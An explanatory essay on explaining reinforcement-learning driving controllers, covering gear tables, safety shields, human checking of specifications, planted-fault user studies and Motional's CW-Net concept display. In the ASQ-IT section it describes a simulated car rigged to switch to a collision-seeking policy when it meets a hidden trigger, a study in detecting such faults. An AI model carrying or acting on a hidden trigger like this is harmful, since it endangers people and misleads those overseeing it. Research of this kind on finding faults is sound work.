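The shift to fifth gear shows how reading the table can reveal an error. The researchers noticed that the entry for high road speed, high engine speed and a light pedal contains gear 5, while the neighboring entries for lower engine speeds contain gear 8. They call a downshift at high speed counterintuitive and suggest that engineers could change the entry to 8 and check whether the policy improves, but they did not try this. The error came from copying the network's policy into the table, since the network itself had stayed in eighth gear.

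They also computed SHAP values for the tree, and these looked reasonable, with higher speed favouring higher gears and stronger acceleration favouring lower ones. The SHAP charts summarise broad tendencies, so one bad entry may not stand out in them.

A table also allows a more systematic check. An engineer might expect that, at the same road speed and pedal position, a faster-turning engine never leads to a lower gear, because shifting up usually slows the engine. A program can immediately compare all 30 entries with this expectation. The table violates it in three places. The researchers noticed one, a drop from gear 8 to 5. The others are a drop from 6 to 3 between 20 and 40 km/h and a drop from 6 to 4 when the driver presses the pedal more than halfway. The last drop may be justified if the driver wants power, but an engineer would need a reason for the other two.

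The table also never selects first gear, so the car pulls away in second. Anyone can see this because the table shows exactly what the controller does, but neither the table nor the tree shows why. The reason, if there is one, lies in the network's training.

### A shield that blocks the pedals

The same approach can make rules about acceleration and braking readable. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies it to the shield on its simulated motorway car. The car can accelerate, brake, change lanes or do nothing. At each step, the shield lists which of these actions the learned policy may choose, and it enforces the 20-metre safe distance.

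To build a shield, engineers need a model of the road and a safety rule. For every situation *s* and action *a*, a program calculates the probability of breaking the rule if the car takes that action now and the safest available action at every later step:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\;\text{risk}(s')$$

Here P is the probability that the action leads to situation *s′*, and risk(*s′*) is the lowest risk achievable from there. The shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a limit, which is zero in the motorway experiment.

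The program then sorts situations into four groups. A situation is safe if every action is acceptable, critical if only some are, dangerous if none are, and unsafe if the car has already broken the rule. One tree shows the current situation's group, a second shows which actions the shield permits there, and a third shows what would follow from a blocked action.

In the researchers' example, the car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The first tree classifies the situation as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second permits only braking because the distance is under 5 metres. The third shows that if the car keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 in the next step and will hit the obstacle within two more steps, even if it then brakes.

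The sizes given earlier for the shield with two lanes and variable speed are in different units. The full policy's 3,553 counts entries in a look-up table that lists the permitted actions for each situation, while the single tree's 113 counts nodes, of which 56 are questions and 57 are answers. The unit matters, since the gear policy has 30 entries as a table but only 15 nodes as a tree. The shield's tree is still far more compact than its table, but the ratio of 3,553 to 113 does not measure how much easier the tree is to understand.

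The average size of the second-level trees, 33 nodes, is also misleading because one tree has 81 nodes and the others are small. The explanation is therefore short in most situations and long in a few.

Unlike the gear tree, these trees are exact, and they reproduce every decision of the shield. They stay small largely because people supplied useful quantities to ask about. One is the distance that would remain before the car broke the rule if it accelerated:

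$$d - (v + \Delta v - v_1) - 20$$

*d* is the distance to the other vehicle, *v* the car's own speed, Δv the increase in that speed and v₁ the other vehicle's speed, with all speeds in metres per time step. If the car is 30 metres behind and would close in by 4 metres in the next step, 6 metres remain. The tree needs only one test on this number instead of many on the distance and the two speeds. The Dresden speed controller had the same difficulty, because it received the car's speed and the speed limit but not the difference between them. The researchers say that another such quantity would drastically shrink the tree for three lanes, but that defining it takes more knowledge of the task.

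An exact explanation of the shield is also only as good as the model behind it. In the two-lane model, every action has exactly one possible outcome, so the guarantee does not cover unexpected outcomes. The distance rule does not forbid unnecessary braking either. The shield would let the policy slow from 29 to 20 m/s on an empty road, and its trees would correctly classify the situation as safe.

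The researchers measure explainability by the number of nodes in the tree and leave a user study for later. A small tree is easier to read than a large one, but that does not show that people can find mistakes in it.

### Can people check rules they can read?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with rules for a simulated robot. They wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time. For a car, such a rule might be

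$$G_{[0,10]}(\text{gap} \ge 20)\;\wedge\;F_{[0,30]}(\text{speed} \le 5)$$

G means "throughout this period" and F means "at some point in this period". The car must keep a gap of at least 20 metres for the first ten seconds and slow to 5 m/s or less at some point in the first thirty. Engineers call a set of such rules a specification. To validate it, a person has to decide whether every behaviour it permits is acceptable. This specification permits a crash in the eleventh second, when the gap rule no longer applies, even though it sounds cautious.

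The experiment used a game of capture the flag on a grid. The robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without going near its stationary opponents. The 62 participants each saw 30 of 60 combinations of a starting position and a specification. They had to say whether the robot would always win, whether it could obey the rules and still lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the rules. Each specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. The researchers paid participants for every correct answer.

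On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have given 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so a person who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to approve the specifications they saw. They usually judged valid ones correctly, but they also usually approved those that allowed the robot to lose. The researchers suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. When checking a controller, wrongly approving it is a worse error than wrongly rejecting it, because faults get through.

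The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English text. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, but even the longest were short. Siu told MIT News (2023) that each set of rules would fit in a single paragraph, whereas real systems need far more.

Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, the field that uses such logic to specify and verify systems. They scored only somewhat higher than the others, and they were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. The other participants were only slightly more confident when they were right. A safety team therefore could not rely on an expert's confidence to decide which checks to repeat.

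In part of *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), students and researchers who knew a related language, linear temporal logic, did an easier task. They judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula, without having to consider every sequence it allowed. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, but people again had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

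In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve performance by making people work through examples. They gave 55 people ten specifications each and asked only whether the robot would always win. In two of the three groups, participants had to draw three winning routes that obeyed a specification before approving it, or one losing route that obeyed it before rejecting it. In one of these two groups, a program checked whether the routes followed the rules.

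| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% |
| Routes, unchecked | 66% |
| Routes, checked by a program | 67% |

The overall average was 65%. It can't be compared directly with the earlier 45%, because guessing between two possible answers gives 50%. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but with about 15 people per group in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of five or ten points.

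The exercise also did little to counter people's tendency to approve specifications. Someone who believes a specification is valid can draw three winning routes and never look for a losing one. The shield's third tree supplies losing routes automatically by showing how a blocked action leads to a violation. Siu and colleagues recommend pairing rules with example behaviours, and suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid rather than whether a particular one is.

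In the game, there is no need to ask people, because the researchers can define winning exactly and a computer can find the losing route. But Hurley and colleagues use winning as a stand-in for wishes that are harder to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". Even when a computer can prove that a controller obeys a rule, a person still has to judge whether the rule covers everything that matters.

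Siu and colleagues don't claim that their figures apply to real robots. Their participants had no practice at this kind of checking, faced no penalty for approving a dangerous rule and didn't know how often to expect a bad one. The gear table is also easier to check than their specifications, because each entry gives one gear for one kind of situation. An engineer who knows gearboxes can judge an entry without imagining every possible drive.

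Some faults, however, appear only when the controller applies several entries in sequence. Below 20 km/h, the table specifies second gear up to 2,091 rpm and third gear above that. Suppose the engine is turning at 2,300 rpm in second. The controller shifts to third, the engine slows to perhaps 1,700 rpm, and the controller shifts back to second. The gearbox could keep switching between the two gears, although each entry looks sensible by itself.

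The benchmark map can prevent this because it also uses the current gear, so it can set a lower speed for shifting back. Laflamme and colleagues report that both the network and the table shift much more often than the benchmark, which they attribute to the lack of a comfort term in the reward. Leaving out the current gear may also contribute. An engineer could suspect the problem by reading the first and third rules together, but would need the gear ratios or a simulation to find out whether it occurs.

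## Simulated highway drivers with planted faults

Laflamme and colleagues found one odd entry by reading their gear table, but nobody knows how many faults they missed. Researchers can count missed faults only if they know where the faults are, so some plant faults in a controller and ask other people to find them. This method needs human participants, unlike that of Irfan and colleagues, who tested explanations by replaying a driving agent's training. Three experiments with simulated cars come closest to measuring fault finding directly. Each compares one kind of explanation with another, and none includes a group that worked without explanations.

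### Ten altered decisions in a simulated town

*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) began with interviews of ten people who work with reinforcement learning. One developer had a tool that attributed a car's acceleration to a traffic light that was about to turn green. The developer doubted that the policy could reason like this and suspected that the real cause was a downhill road. The tool had learned from explanations written by people who watched the car, so it gave reasons a human driver might have had, whether or not the policy used them.

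The researchers' own tool, LangXRL, computes its explanations from the network. It erases one object at a time from the image, such as a pedestrian, and measures how much the probabilities of the network's actions change:

$$I_i = D_{JS}\big[\,\pi(\cdot \mid \text{observations})\;\|\;\pi(\cdot \mid \text{observations without object } i)\,\big]$$

D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The tool finds the object with the largest influence on the decision and the object that the decision affects most. It then fills in a sentence template, for example that the car saw a pedestrian moving right, so it braked to avoid the pedestrian. Users can also edit what the car observed and see whether it acts differently, though some participants did not know which values to change.

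Seven developers used the tool on cars in the CARLA driving simulator, in a town with 30 pedestrians and 150 cars driven by learned controllers. The researchers had replaced the network's decision with a different one at ten moments and asked the developers to report anything abnormal. Each developer also used a baseline tool that showed plain-text explanations learned from human explanations. The interviewee had complained about explanations like these.

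With LangXRL, the developers flagged 94 decisions, 61 of which the researchers had altered. The reported detection rate of 87.1% implies 70 altered decisions in total, ten for each developer. The baseline's rate of 66.2% does not correspond to a whole number of decisions out of 70, so either it was calculated from a different total or it is wrong.

Each of the seven developers also gave ten of the seventy answers, so one very good or very poor developer affects the result more than if seventy people had given one answer each. Wu and colleagues do not give individual scores or the order in which the developers used the two tools. If most of them used LangXRL second, practice could explain part of its lead.

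The planted faults may also have been easier to spot because the altered decisions were not the network's own, so an explanation computed from the network could clash with what the car did. In the study's other task, a battle game, one developer described inferring that something was wrong when the tool highlighted a unit's poor health but the unit attacked. A policy that has learned a bad rule produces no such mismatch. If it brakes for shadows, erasing the shadow will change its decision, and the explanation will match the braking. The developer then has to recognise that a shadow is a bad reason to brake.

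### Why most flags could still be wrong

Wu and colleagues asked other practitioners to review the 33 flags that did not match an altered decision. The reviewers agreed that 27 of the flagged decisions were abnormal and rejected the other six. The reported "mis-identified abnormality rate" of 18.2% is six out of these 33. The rate would be 6.4% if it were calculated from all 94 flags, including the 61 that did match an altered decision.

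The false alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that people flag. Neither figure measures this, and the rate can't be calculated because the researchers do not report how many sound decisions the developers looked at. If each developer looked at 50 decisions in total, about 250 would be sound across all developers, and the rate would be 2.4%. At 200 decisions each, the rate would be about 0.5%.

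The reviewers could also have been wrong about the 27. Another interviewee said it is hard to tell a bad decision from a correct but sophisticated one. As a further check, the researchers changed the decisions that developers had reported, and the cars' success rate rose from 20.6% to 62.3%. But these changes also undid much of the damage from the planted faults, so the increase does not show how many of the 27 were real faults.

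The false alarm rate matters because faults are rare in a controller that is nearly ready for the road. Suppose that a share *p* of decisions is faulty, and that an engineer flags a share *d* of the faulty decisions and a share *f* of the sound ones. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose an engineer flags 87% of faulty decisions and 2% of sound ones. If one decision in ten is faulty, about 83% of the engineer's flags are correct. If one in 1,000 is faulty, only about 4% are. The table shows the results for 100,000 decisions at this lower rate, 100 of which are faulty. The false alarm rates are illustrative.

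| Detection | False alarms | Faulty decisions flagged | Sound decisions flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 2% | 66 | 1,998 | 3.2% |
| 87% | 2% | 87 | 1,998 | 4.2% |
| 100% | 2% | 100 | 1,998 | 4.8% |
| 87% | 0.1% | 87 | 100 | 47% |

Raising detection from 66% to 87%, roughly LangXRL's advantage over the baseline, barely changes the last column, while reducing false alarms changes it a great deal. At ten decisions a second, 100,000 decisions take less than three hours of driving, and an engineer who reviewed them all would raise about twelve false alarms per minute of driving.

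A second check of each flag would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, 76 real faults and 40 false alarms would remain, so about 65% of the flags would be correct. However, the engineer would miss 24 faults instead of 13. Independence is a strong assumption. A rerun with altered inputs might come close to it, but a colleague who looks at the same misleading chart would tend to make the same mistakes.

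### Searching for what sets off a fault

An engineer may already know that a car misbehaves but need to find out when. Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023), in *ASQ-IT*, gave people this task on a simulated highway, shown from above with cars as rectangles. The faulty car normally drove under an ordinary policy. Whenever it was in lane 2 with another car below it on the screen, it switched to a second policy whose goal was to hit other vehicles. A longer paper on the same experiment, also called *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), reports each participant's scores.

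The thirteen participants were graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, a search tool for recorded driving. They chose from menus how a clip should start and end and what should change or stay the same in between, and the tool showed them matching clips. The menus allow 30,000 queries. The other five used HIGHLIGHTS, an existing method that picks the moments when the choice of action matters most according to the policy's own estimates. It showed them forty clips in a fixed order.

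The participants first practised on another faulty car. The researchers then told them that this car tried to cause collisions, showed them two clips of it, and asked what might trigger the behaviour. The participants checked their guesses with their tool and gave one final answer. An answer earned three points if it gave only the exact trigger, two if it included the exact trigger among several guesses, and one if it was partly correct, such as naming only the lane.

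| | Query tool (8 people) | Video summaries (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Had the exact trigger among their first guesses | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score for first guesses | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answer | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

The query group improved and the video group got worse, but thirteen people are too few to show that the tool made the difference. If the five correct final answers had been spread at random among them, the query group would have had at least four 32% of the time. The video group also made better first guesses, and the researchers could not tell whether this was due to chance or to the tools.

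The participants' methods are more informative than their scores. One person in the query group suspected the true trigger and searched for clips that matched it. They then searched for clips with a car below in any lane, and also tested whether lane 2 alone was enough. The video group could not request clips that might prove them wrong. Three of the five rejected the correct trigger in favour of a broader answer that was only partly right. One said that even 100 videos would not help "because I need to refute". In the capture-the-flag experiments, people tended to approve a set of rules once they had found a winning plan. A search tool at least makes it easy to look for counterexamples.

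ASQ-IT shows what the car did, and users have to infer why. Its clips are real recordings, so they show the controller's actual behaviour, but users can find a fault's trigger only if it occurs in the recordings and the menus can express it. In this experiment the trigger combined a lane with a position relative to another car. The menus offered both, but not speed or distance, which people in an earlier usability test had asked for. A car that misbehaved only when closing on another at more than 10 m/s would have been much harder to diagnose.

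### Explaining a crash by how the car could have avoided it

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. For a single decision, the usual method looks for the situation *s′* closest to the real situation *s* in which the policy π would have taken another action *a′*:

$$s' = \arg\min_{s'}\; \text{distance}(s, s') \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi(s') = a'$$

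The braking law used earlier to illustrate Shapley values shows how this works. With a gap of 20 metres and a car ahead that was 4 m/s slower, it braked at 3 m/s². It would not have braked if the gap had been 50 metres, or if the car ahead had been 2 m/s faster than the controlled car. Which change is smaller depends on how many metres the designer treats as equal to 1 m/s. An engineer can check either claim with a single rerun.

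Such an explanation can be true without helping to prevent a crash. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) gives the example of a car that would not have crashed in the left lane, but could not have moved there because another vehicle was in the way. Its method changes the car's actions instead. It takes the last five actions before a crash (changing lanes, speeding up, slowing down or carrying on) and searches for a similar sequence that avoids the crash. It favours sequences that change few actions, change later actions rather than earlier ones, and still avoid the crash if other drivers behave differently.

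The learned controller crashed in 247 of 1,000 drives in the highway simulator. ACTER found an alternative for 89% of these crashes, and on average the alternatives avoided the crash in 85% of simulations in which other drivers behaved differently. Nobody planted these failures, so they are more natural than deliberately altered decisions.

Gajcin and Dusparic then recruited 60 people online and divided them into two groups. One group saw which past action to change and what to do instead, while the other saw only which action to change. Everyone studied ten crashes with explanations and then judged ten new ones without explanations. For each new crash, they had to identify the action that mattered and say how the car could have avoided the crash. The researchers dropped one of the new crashes because of a display error.

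The groups did about equally well. People who had seen the full explanations identified the action in 42.59% of cases, compared with 42.22% for the others, and found a way to avoid the crash in 17.03%, compared with 18.5%. These percentages fit two groups of 30, which would make the first difference one answer out of 270. Both groups had practised with some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether both kinds helped or neither did.

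Even so, the group with full explanations rated them significantly more useful, more detailed and easier to act on, and reported more confidence in their understanding of the car. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) warn against judging explanations by such ratings alone in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. An engineer who becomes more confident but no more accurate may stop looking for faults too soon.

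The test was demanding because participants had to apply what they had learned to new crashes, while Wu's developers could read an explanation of each decision they were judging. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that following several actions and vehicles at once was too complex for non-experts, and want to repeat the study with experts. But showing the explanations during the test would have made it too easy, because a counterfactual explanation contains the answer. To fix the policy, an engineer also needs to know why it chose the wrong action, and a way to avoid one crash doesn't explain that.

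### Hidden faults outside driving

Two experiments with other kinds of controller found much larger benefits. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) showed 60 non-experts two AI players of the video game Space Invaders, one of which could not see its own ship. The researchers had tried other faults but rejected them as too obvious. For instance, a player that could not see half the screen stayed in the other half. The final two players scored about equally well, and watching them did not reveal which was faulty.

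Participants chose the faulty player after watching a video and again after studying 20 explanations. One group saw computer-generated images showing the smallest change to the screen that would have changed the player's action. The number of people who chose correctly rose from 17 of 30 to 27, and 18 could also name the fault, which none could do before. The other group saw real screenshots in which the player had acted differently. These often differed from the original screen in many ways, and the number who chose correctly fell from 19 of 30 to 14. The fall could be due to chance, but the lack of any improvement suggests that a second look was not enough by itself to help people choose correctly.

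This makes the driving results harder to interpret, because a poor explanation may be worse than none. Eleven of Wu's 14 participants, who included users and developers, noticed baseline explanations that did not fit the car's behaviour. One such explanation was that the car accelerated because the light was green, when it was red. Some of LangXRL's advantage over the baseline may therefore come from the baseline misleading people.

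Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, compared people who received explanations with people who did not. A simulated robot failed to make coffee because the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. All participants saw a video and four snapshots. For each snapshot, 37 of them also saw a generated picture of what the surroundings should have looked like for the robot to act correctly. This group identified the cause in 64.9% of cases and took no longer than the 33 people without the pictures, who identified it in 26.5%. Random guessing would have been right in 6% of cases.

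For a car that brakes at a bridge's shadow, a similar picture might show the same road without the shadow. The robot had trained in one fixed layout so that it would fail when something moved, and comparing the two pictures could directly reveal the change. But a car trained on thousands of roads has no single expected scene to compare against. The explanations also raised trust in the robot, even though it had failed in every scenario.

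### People who know that something is wrong

In all of these experiments, people knew there was something to find. Wu and colleagues asked for abnormal decisions, Amitai and colleagues told participants what the fault was, and Gajcin and Dusparic showed only crashes. People who expect a fault look harder and report one more readily, so they catch more real faults but also raise more false alarms. A safety driver several hours into an uneventful shift hasn't been told to expect a fault. The students in the ASQ-IT experiment also never examined a car without a fault, so the results don't show how often they would have wrongly reported one.

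*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) describes a driving experiment with a similar warning. Participants directed a simulated car at junctions, and the system suggested a direction and gave a reason. The experimenters told participants that the system would sometimes be wrong but the map was always right, and measured "inappropriate compliance" with the system's suggestions. Participants could check every suggestion against the map, but an engineer checking a car's braking has no such reference, because the right action is often a matter of judgement.

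A stronger driving experiment could use the comfort controller and the copying controller described earlier, which nobody could tell apart by watching a car pull away steadily on a clear road. Researchers could show some engineers only videos, others the coloured charts, and others a tool for rerunning decisions, without telling them how many controllers were faulty. A fourth group could read text with no useful information, like the control group in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), which read that the car had learned from human experts, whatever the car was doing. That experiment tested people's mental models and did not use planted faults.

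### Testing explanations by repairing the controller

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, reviewed earlier fault-finding studies, including those by Wu and Olson and those on ASQ-IT, and found none that compared several explanation methods on the same controlled set of faults. They propose a benchmark, EvalXRL, that gives a code-writing language model a faulty controller and one explanation method, which the model can use as often as its budget allows. The model then tries to fix the controller and is scored on how well the repaired version performs, so no one has to judge whether it described the fault correctly.

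The design includes a condition with no explanation method, which the driving experiments lacked. In another condition, the model receives a plain description of the fault, which shows how much a perfect diagnosis would help. Rachum and colleagues have reason to insist on the first condition, because in a 2023 benchmark they cite, no explanation method improved a language model's predictions over the baseline without explanations.

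They have published the design but no results. The planned tasks are a simple treasure hunt, cooling a data centre and controlling traffic lights, none of which involves driving a car. Some of the faults would also apply to cars. One is a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, and a speed sensor could have a similar error. Another is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes a controller give much less weight to later rewards. For a speed controller that decides ten times a second, a reward one second away would count for about six millionths of an immediate one, so the controller would gain almost nothing by slowing down early for a lower speed limit.

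Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that helps a language model may not help a human engineer, and they plan to compare the two. The model can also read the source code, so it might find the single line that sets the discount factor without using an explanation. The condition without an explanation method would reveal this, because the repair would succeed there too.

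## A test car that shows the concepts behind its braking

Safety drivers have to cope with faults that no researcher planted, so nobody can tell them in advance what to look for. Engineers at the robotaxi company Motional and researchers at MIT studied three surprising, unplanned stops by a real test car. Their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), shows the driver short labels such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist" while the car drives. Eoin Kenny and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and Nature published an expanded version in September 2026.

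### A planner that scores possible trajectories

Kenny and colleagues built CW-Net onto DriveIRL, a motion planner. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues tested DriveIRL in heavy traffic in Las Vegas (*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Perception software gives DriveIRL a map, a route and a list of road users with their types, positions and speeds, rather than camera images.

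The planner uses these to generate 50 to 150 candidate trajectories, which range from hard braking at 5 m/s² to moderate acceleration at 1.5 m/s². A hand-written safety filter then rejects any candidate that would bring the car closer than 1.5 metres to the vehicle ahead, assuming that the car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes firmly while every other vehicle brakes hard. A neural network scores the remaining candidates, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

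Only the scoring is learned. For each candidate, the network receives the time to collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, the largest jerk, the speed limit and a few other features. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained it on more than 500 hours of expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning, the form of imitation that infers what the expert was trying to achieve. The training turns the scores *r* into probabilities:

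$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\,r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\,r(\tau')}}$$

Suppose the three candidates are scored 1.0 for braking, 2.0 for holding speed and 0.5 for accelerating. Their probabilities are then 23%, 63% and 14%. If the human driver held speed in that situation, training adjusts the network to raise the probability of holding speed above 63%.

To explain why this car braked, then, an engineer has to explain why a braking candidate scored higher than the rest. DriveIRL already helps somewhat with this, because it computes a separate score for each kind of feature and adds the scores up. But the features influence one another inside the network before the scores are added, so the score for time to collision may also depend on the speed limit.

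### Concepts in place of the last layer

Just before it produces a score, the network holds a list of numbers *z* that nobody can read. In the original planner, a last layer *h* turns these numbers into the score. Kenny and colleagues replaced it with two new steps. The first, *g*, turns the numbers into a value for each named concept, and the second, *f*, turns the concept values into a score:

$$\text{original: } r = h(z) \qquad\qquad \text{CW-Net: } c = g(z), \quad r = f(c)$$

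The display shows the concept values *c*. The first set of concepts in CW-Net matches tags that Phan-Minh and colleagues had already added to their recordings: stopped, driving slowly, close to another road user, and approaching a stopped vehicle.

Training minimises two penalties, called losses. The first penalises wrong concepts. The standard penalty for a yes-or-no label is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If there is a stopped vehicle ahead, the penalty is 0.11 when the network gives that a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when it gives 0.1. The second loss penalises CW-Net for driving differently from the original planner. Without it, the new scoring layer might use the concepts well but still change how the car drives.

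The copying worked well on average, changing the driving scores by less than 1% in the preprint. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account of the work, repeats that figure. There could still be odd individual decisions, like the gear table's downshift, that barely affect the average. But CW-Net can drive the car itself, and then the driver sees an explanation of the planner actually in use.

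### What "causally faithful" covers

Kenny and colleagues call these explanations causally faithful. Unlike SHAP values, the concept values are used to make the decision, and they are the scoring layer's only input. Tomov contrasts this approach with natural-language explanations, which people can understand but which may be inaccurate.

An engineer who suspects that "approaching stopped vehicle" caused a stop can also test this directly by setting that value to zero, recomputing the scores and checking whether the car would still brake. The original network has no single number to change for such a test.

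The claim is sound for the concept layer as a whole, but it covers less than a driver might assume. To begin with, a high value on the display doesn't mean that the concept decided anything. Take a simplified scoring layer that subtracts three times each concept value:

| Candidate | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | "Close to cyclist" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.60 | 0.90 | −4.50 |
| Hold speed | 0.95 | 0.90 | −5.55 |

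Braking ranks first by 1.05. The whole margin comes from the stopped vehicle, because the cyclist value is the same for both candidates. A driver who sees 0.90 for the cyclist could easily conclude that the car braked for the cyclist. To prevent this mistake, the display would have to show how much each concept changed the ranking, not just how active it was.

The concept values must differ between candidates, or every candidate would get the same score and the planner couldn't choose. They must differ even when the label describes the scene in front of the car, which is the same whatever the car does next. The values can therefore carry information that the label doesn't mention. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) make this objection to a family of networks that predict through named concepts in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They argue that a unit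 that predicts a concept well may still encode other things.

In CW-Net the second loss makes this more likely, since the scoring layer can copy the original planner more closely if the concept values carry extra detail. "Approaching stopped vehicle" might be 0.91 for one candidate and 0.93 for another. Anyone reading the display would take both as a yes, but the difference of 0.02 could decide which candidate wins. That difference might reflect how smooth the candidate is rather than anything about stopped vehicles. The explanation would still be causally faithful in the paper's sense, because the value did determine the choice, but the concept's name would be misleading. Almudévar and colleagues propose a training penalty that removes everything except the concept itself from these values.

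The causal claim doesn't apply to the parallel variant of CW-Net, in which the concepts are computed alongside the planner's decision and do not feed into it. This variant's labels can show that the network has some information about a stopped vehicle, but not that the planner used it. The preprint explains one of its three road situations with this variant, so the causal guarantee covers only the other two.

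Finally, something other than the planner may stop the car. Motional's own test with a cyclist is a counterexample to Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking and the car can display which one.

### Parked cars, a cone and a cyclist

An experienced safety operator sat in the driver's seat during the tests. According to Tomov, the team used an earlier experimental planner with "notable gaps", which CW-Net could help to explain. Motional has since moved on to other designs, such as the planner in *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which drove a car for more than 500 miles in and around Las Vegas.

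In one situation, the car stopped beside parked cars. A driver could explain this stop in several ways, each suggesting that the car will do something different next. If the planner has mistaken a parked car for a vehicle stopped in its lane, the car will wait behind it until someone takes over. If the planner stopped because the parked cars are too close at the side, moving over by half a metre may be enough for the car to continue. The two stops look identical from the driver's seat, but a display with separate labels for closeness and for approaching a stopped vehicle can distinguish them. The driver can then check the label by moving the car sideways and trying again.

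The second situation was a case of phantom braking. The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed the cone was the cause. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" although no stopped vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped.

Removing the cone was the decisive test of the operator's belief, and it didn't require CW-Net. The display gave the team a better guess about the cause. Without it, they would have known little more than that the cone wasn't causing the stops. Tomov says that the explanation helped the researchers predict the stops and eventually fix the fault, and that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data. The label alone can't establish the second claim. An engineer would first have to rule out a phantom vehicle in DriveIRL's list of road users, and then change the planner's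 other inputs, such as the map or the car's own speed, one at a time.

In the most instructive of the three cases, the car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver believed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the driver noticed that the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and became more careful around the cyclist before anyone knew the full cause.

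The accounts of what went wrong differ slightly. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* says the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, a newsletter report on the Nature paper, says more exactly that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the experimental planner to receive cyclists as an input. The planner chose trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a rule-based backup overrode them and braked.

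The display gave the driver a reason to suspect a fault, but diagnosing it required the later analysis of the planned trajectories. The display was still useful, because the car's behaviour gave no hint of the fault. Each successful stop would have made the driver a little more confident in a planner that did not account for cyclists.

### A simpler way to find the cyclist fault

Motional runs experimental planners on the road inside software called Lab2Car (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024). Lab2Car treats the planner's trajectory as a rough sketch. It adds limits based on the edges of the road and the predicted positions of other road users, then computes a comfortable trajectory that stays within those limits and follows the sketch where it can. In Lab2Car's most cautious setting, the car always yields to anything it expects to cross its path.

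This can make a bad planner look good. Heim and colleagues ran Urban Driver, a planner trained by imitation, through 1,602 simulated scenes based on recorded drives. Front collisions fell from 0.057 per scene when Lab2Car only followed the sketch to 0.010 in the cautious setting, but the car also covered only about half the distance, 112 metres instead of 215.

Heim and colleagues point out that engineers can find such faults by comparing the sketch with the final trajectory. In the cyclist case, the sketch continued through the cyclist while the final trajectory stopped. Comparing the two would have exposed the fault on the first approach, without concepts or a judgement about what counts as a low value. A dashboard could even show the safety driver a plain message that the backup was braking and the planner was not. Concepts are more useful when the planner itself brakes, as it apparently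 did near the cone, because the sketch and the final trajectory then agree and comparing them reveals nothing.

The backup can't correct a planner that stops too much, either. On Motional's test track, Urban Driver repeatedly stayed still after stopping. Heim and colleagues say only that the reasons were unrelated to Lab2Car, but the behavior looks a lot like the inertia problem in other cars trained by imitation.

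### How often the labels are right

Although the concepts played a role in the decision, they were often wrong about the road. In the preprint, CW-Net's average recall (the share of cases with a concept present in which it reports the concept) was 77%, and its average precision (the share of its reports that are correct) was 23%. For every 1,000 scenes that contain a given concept, a network with these averages would correctly report it in 770 and wrongly report it in about 2,580 others.

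The preprint also gives an F1 score, which combines the two measures:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Values of 0.23 and 0.77 give an F1 of 0.35, but the reported figure is 0.31, probably because the researchers averaged the F1 scores of the individual concepts. That would mean some concepts did much worse than the overall figures suggest.

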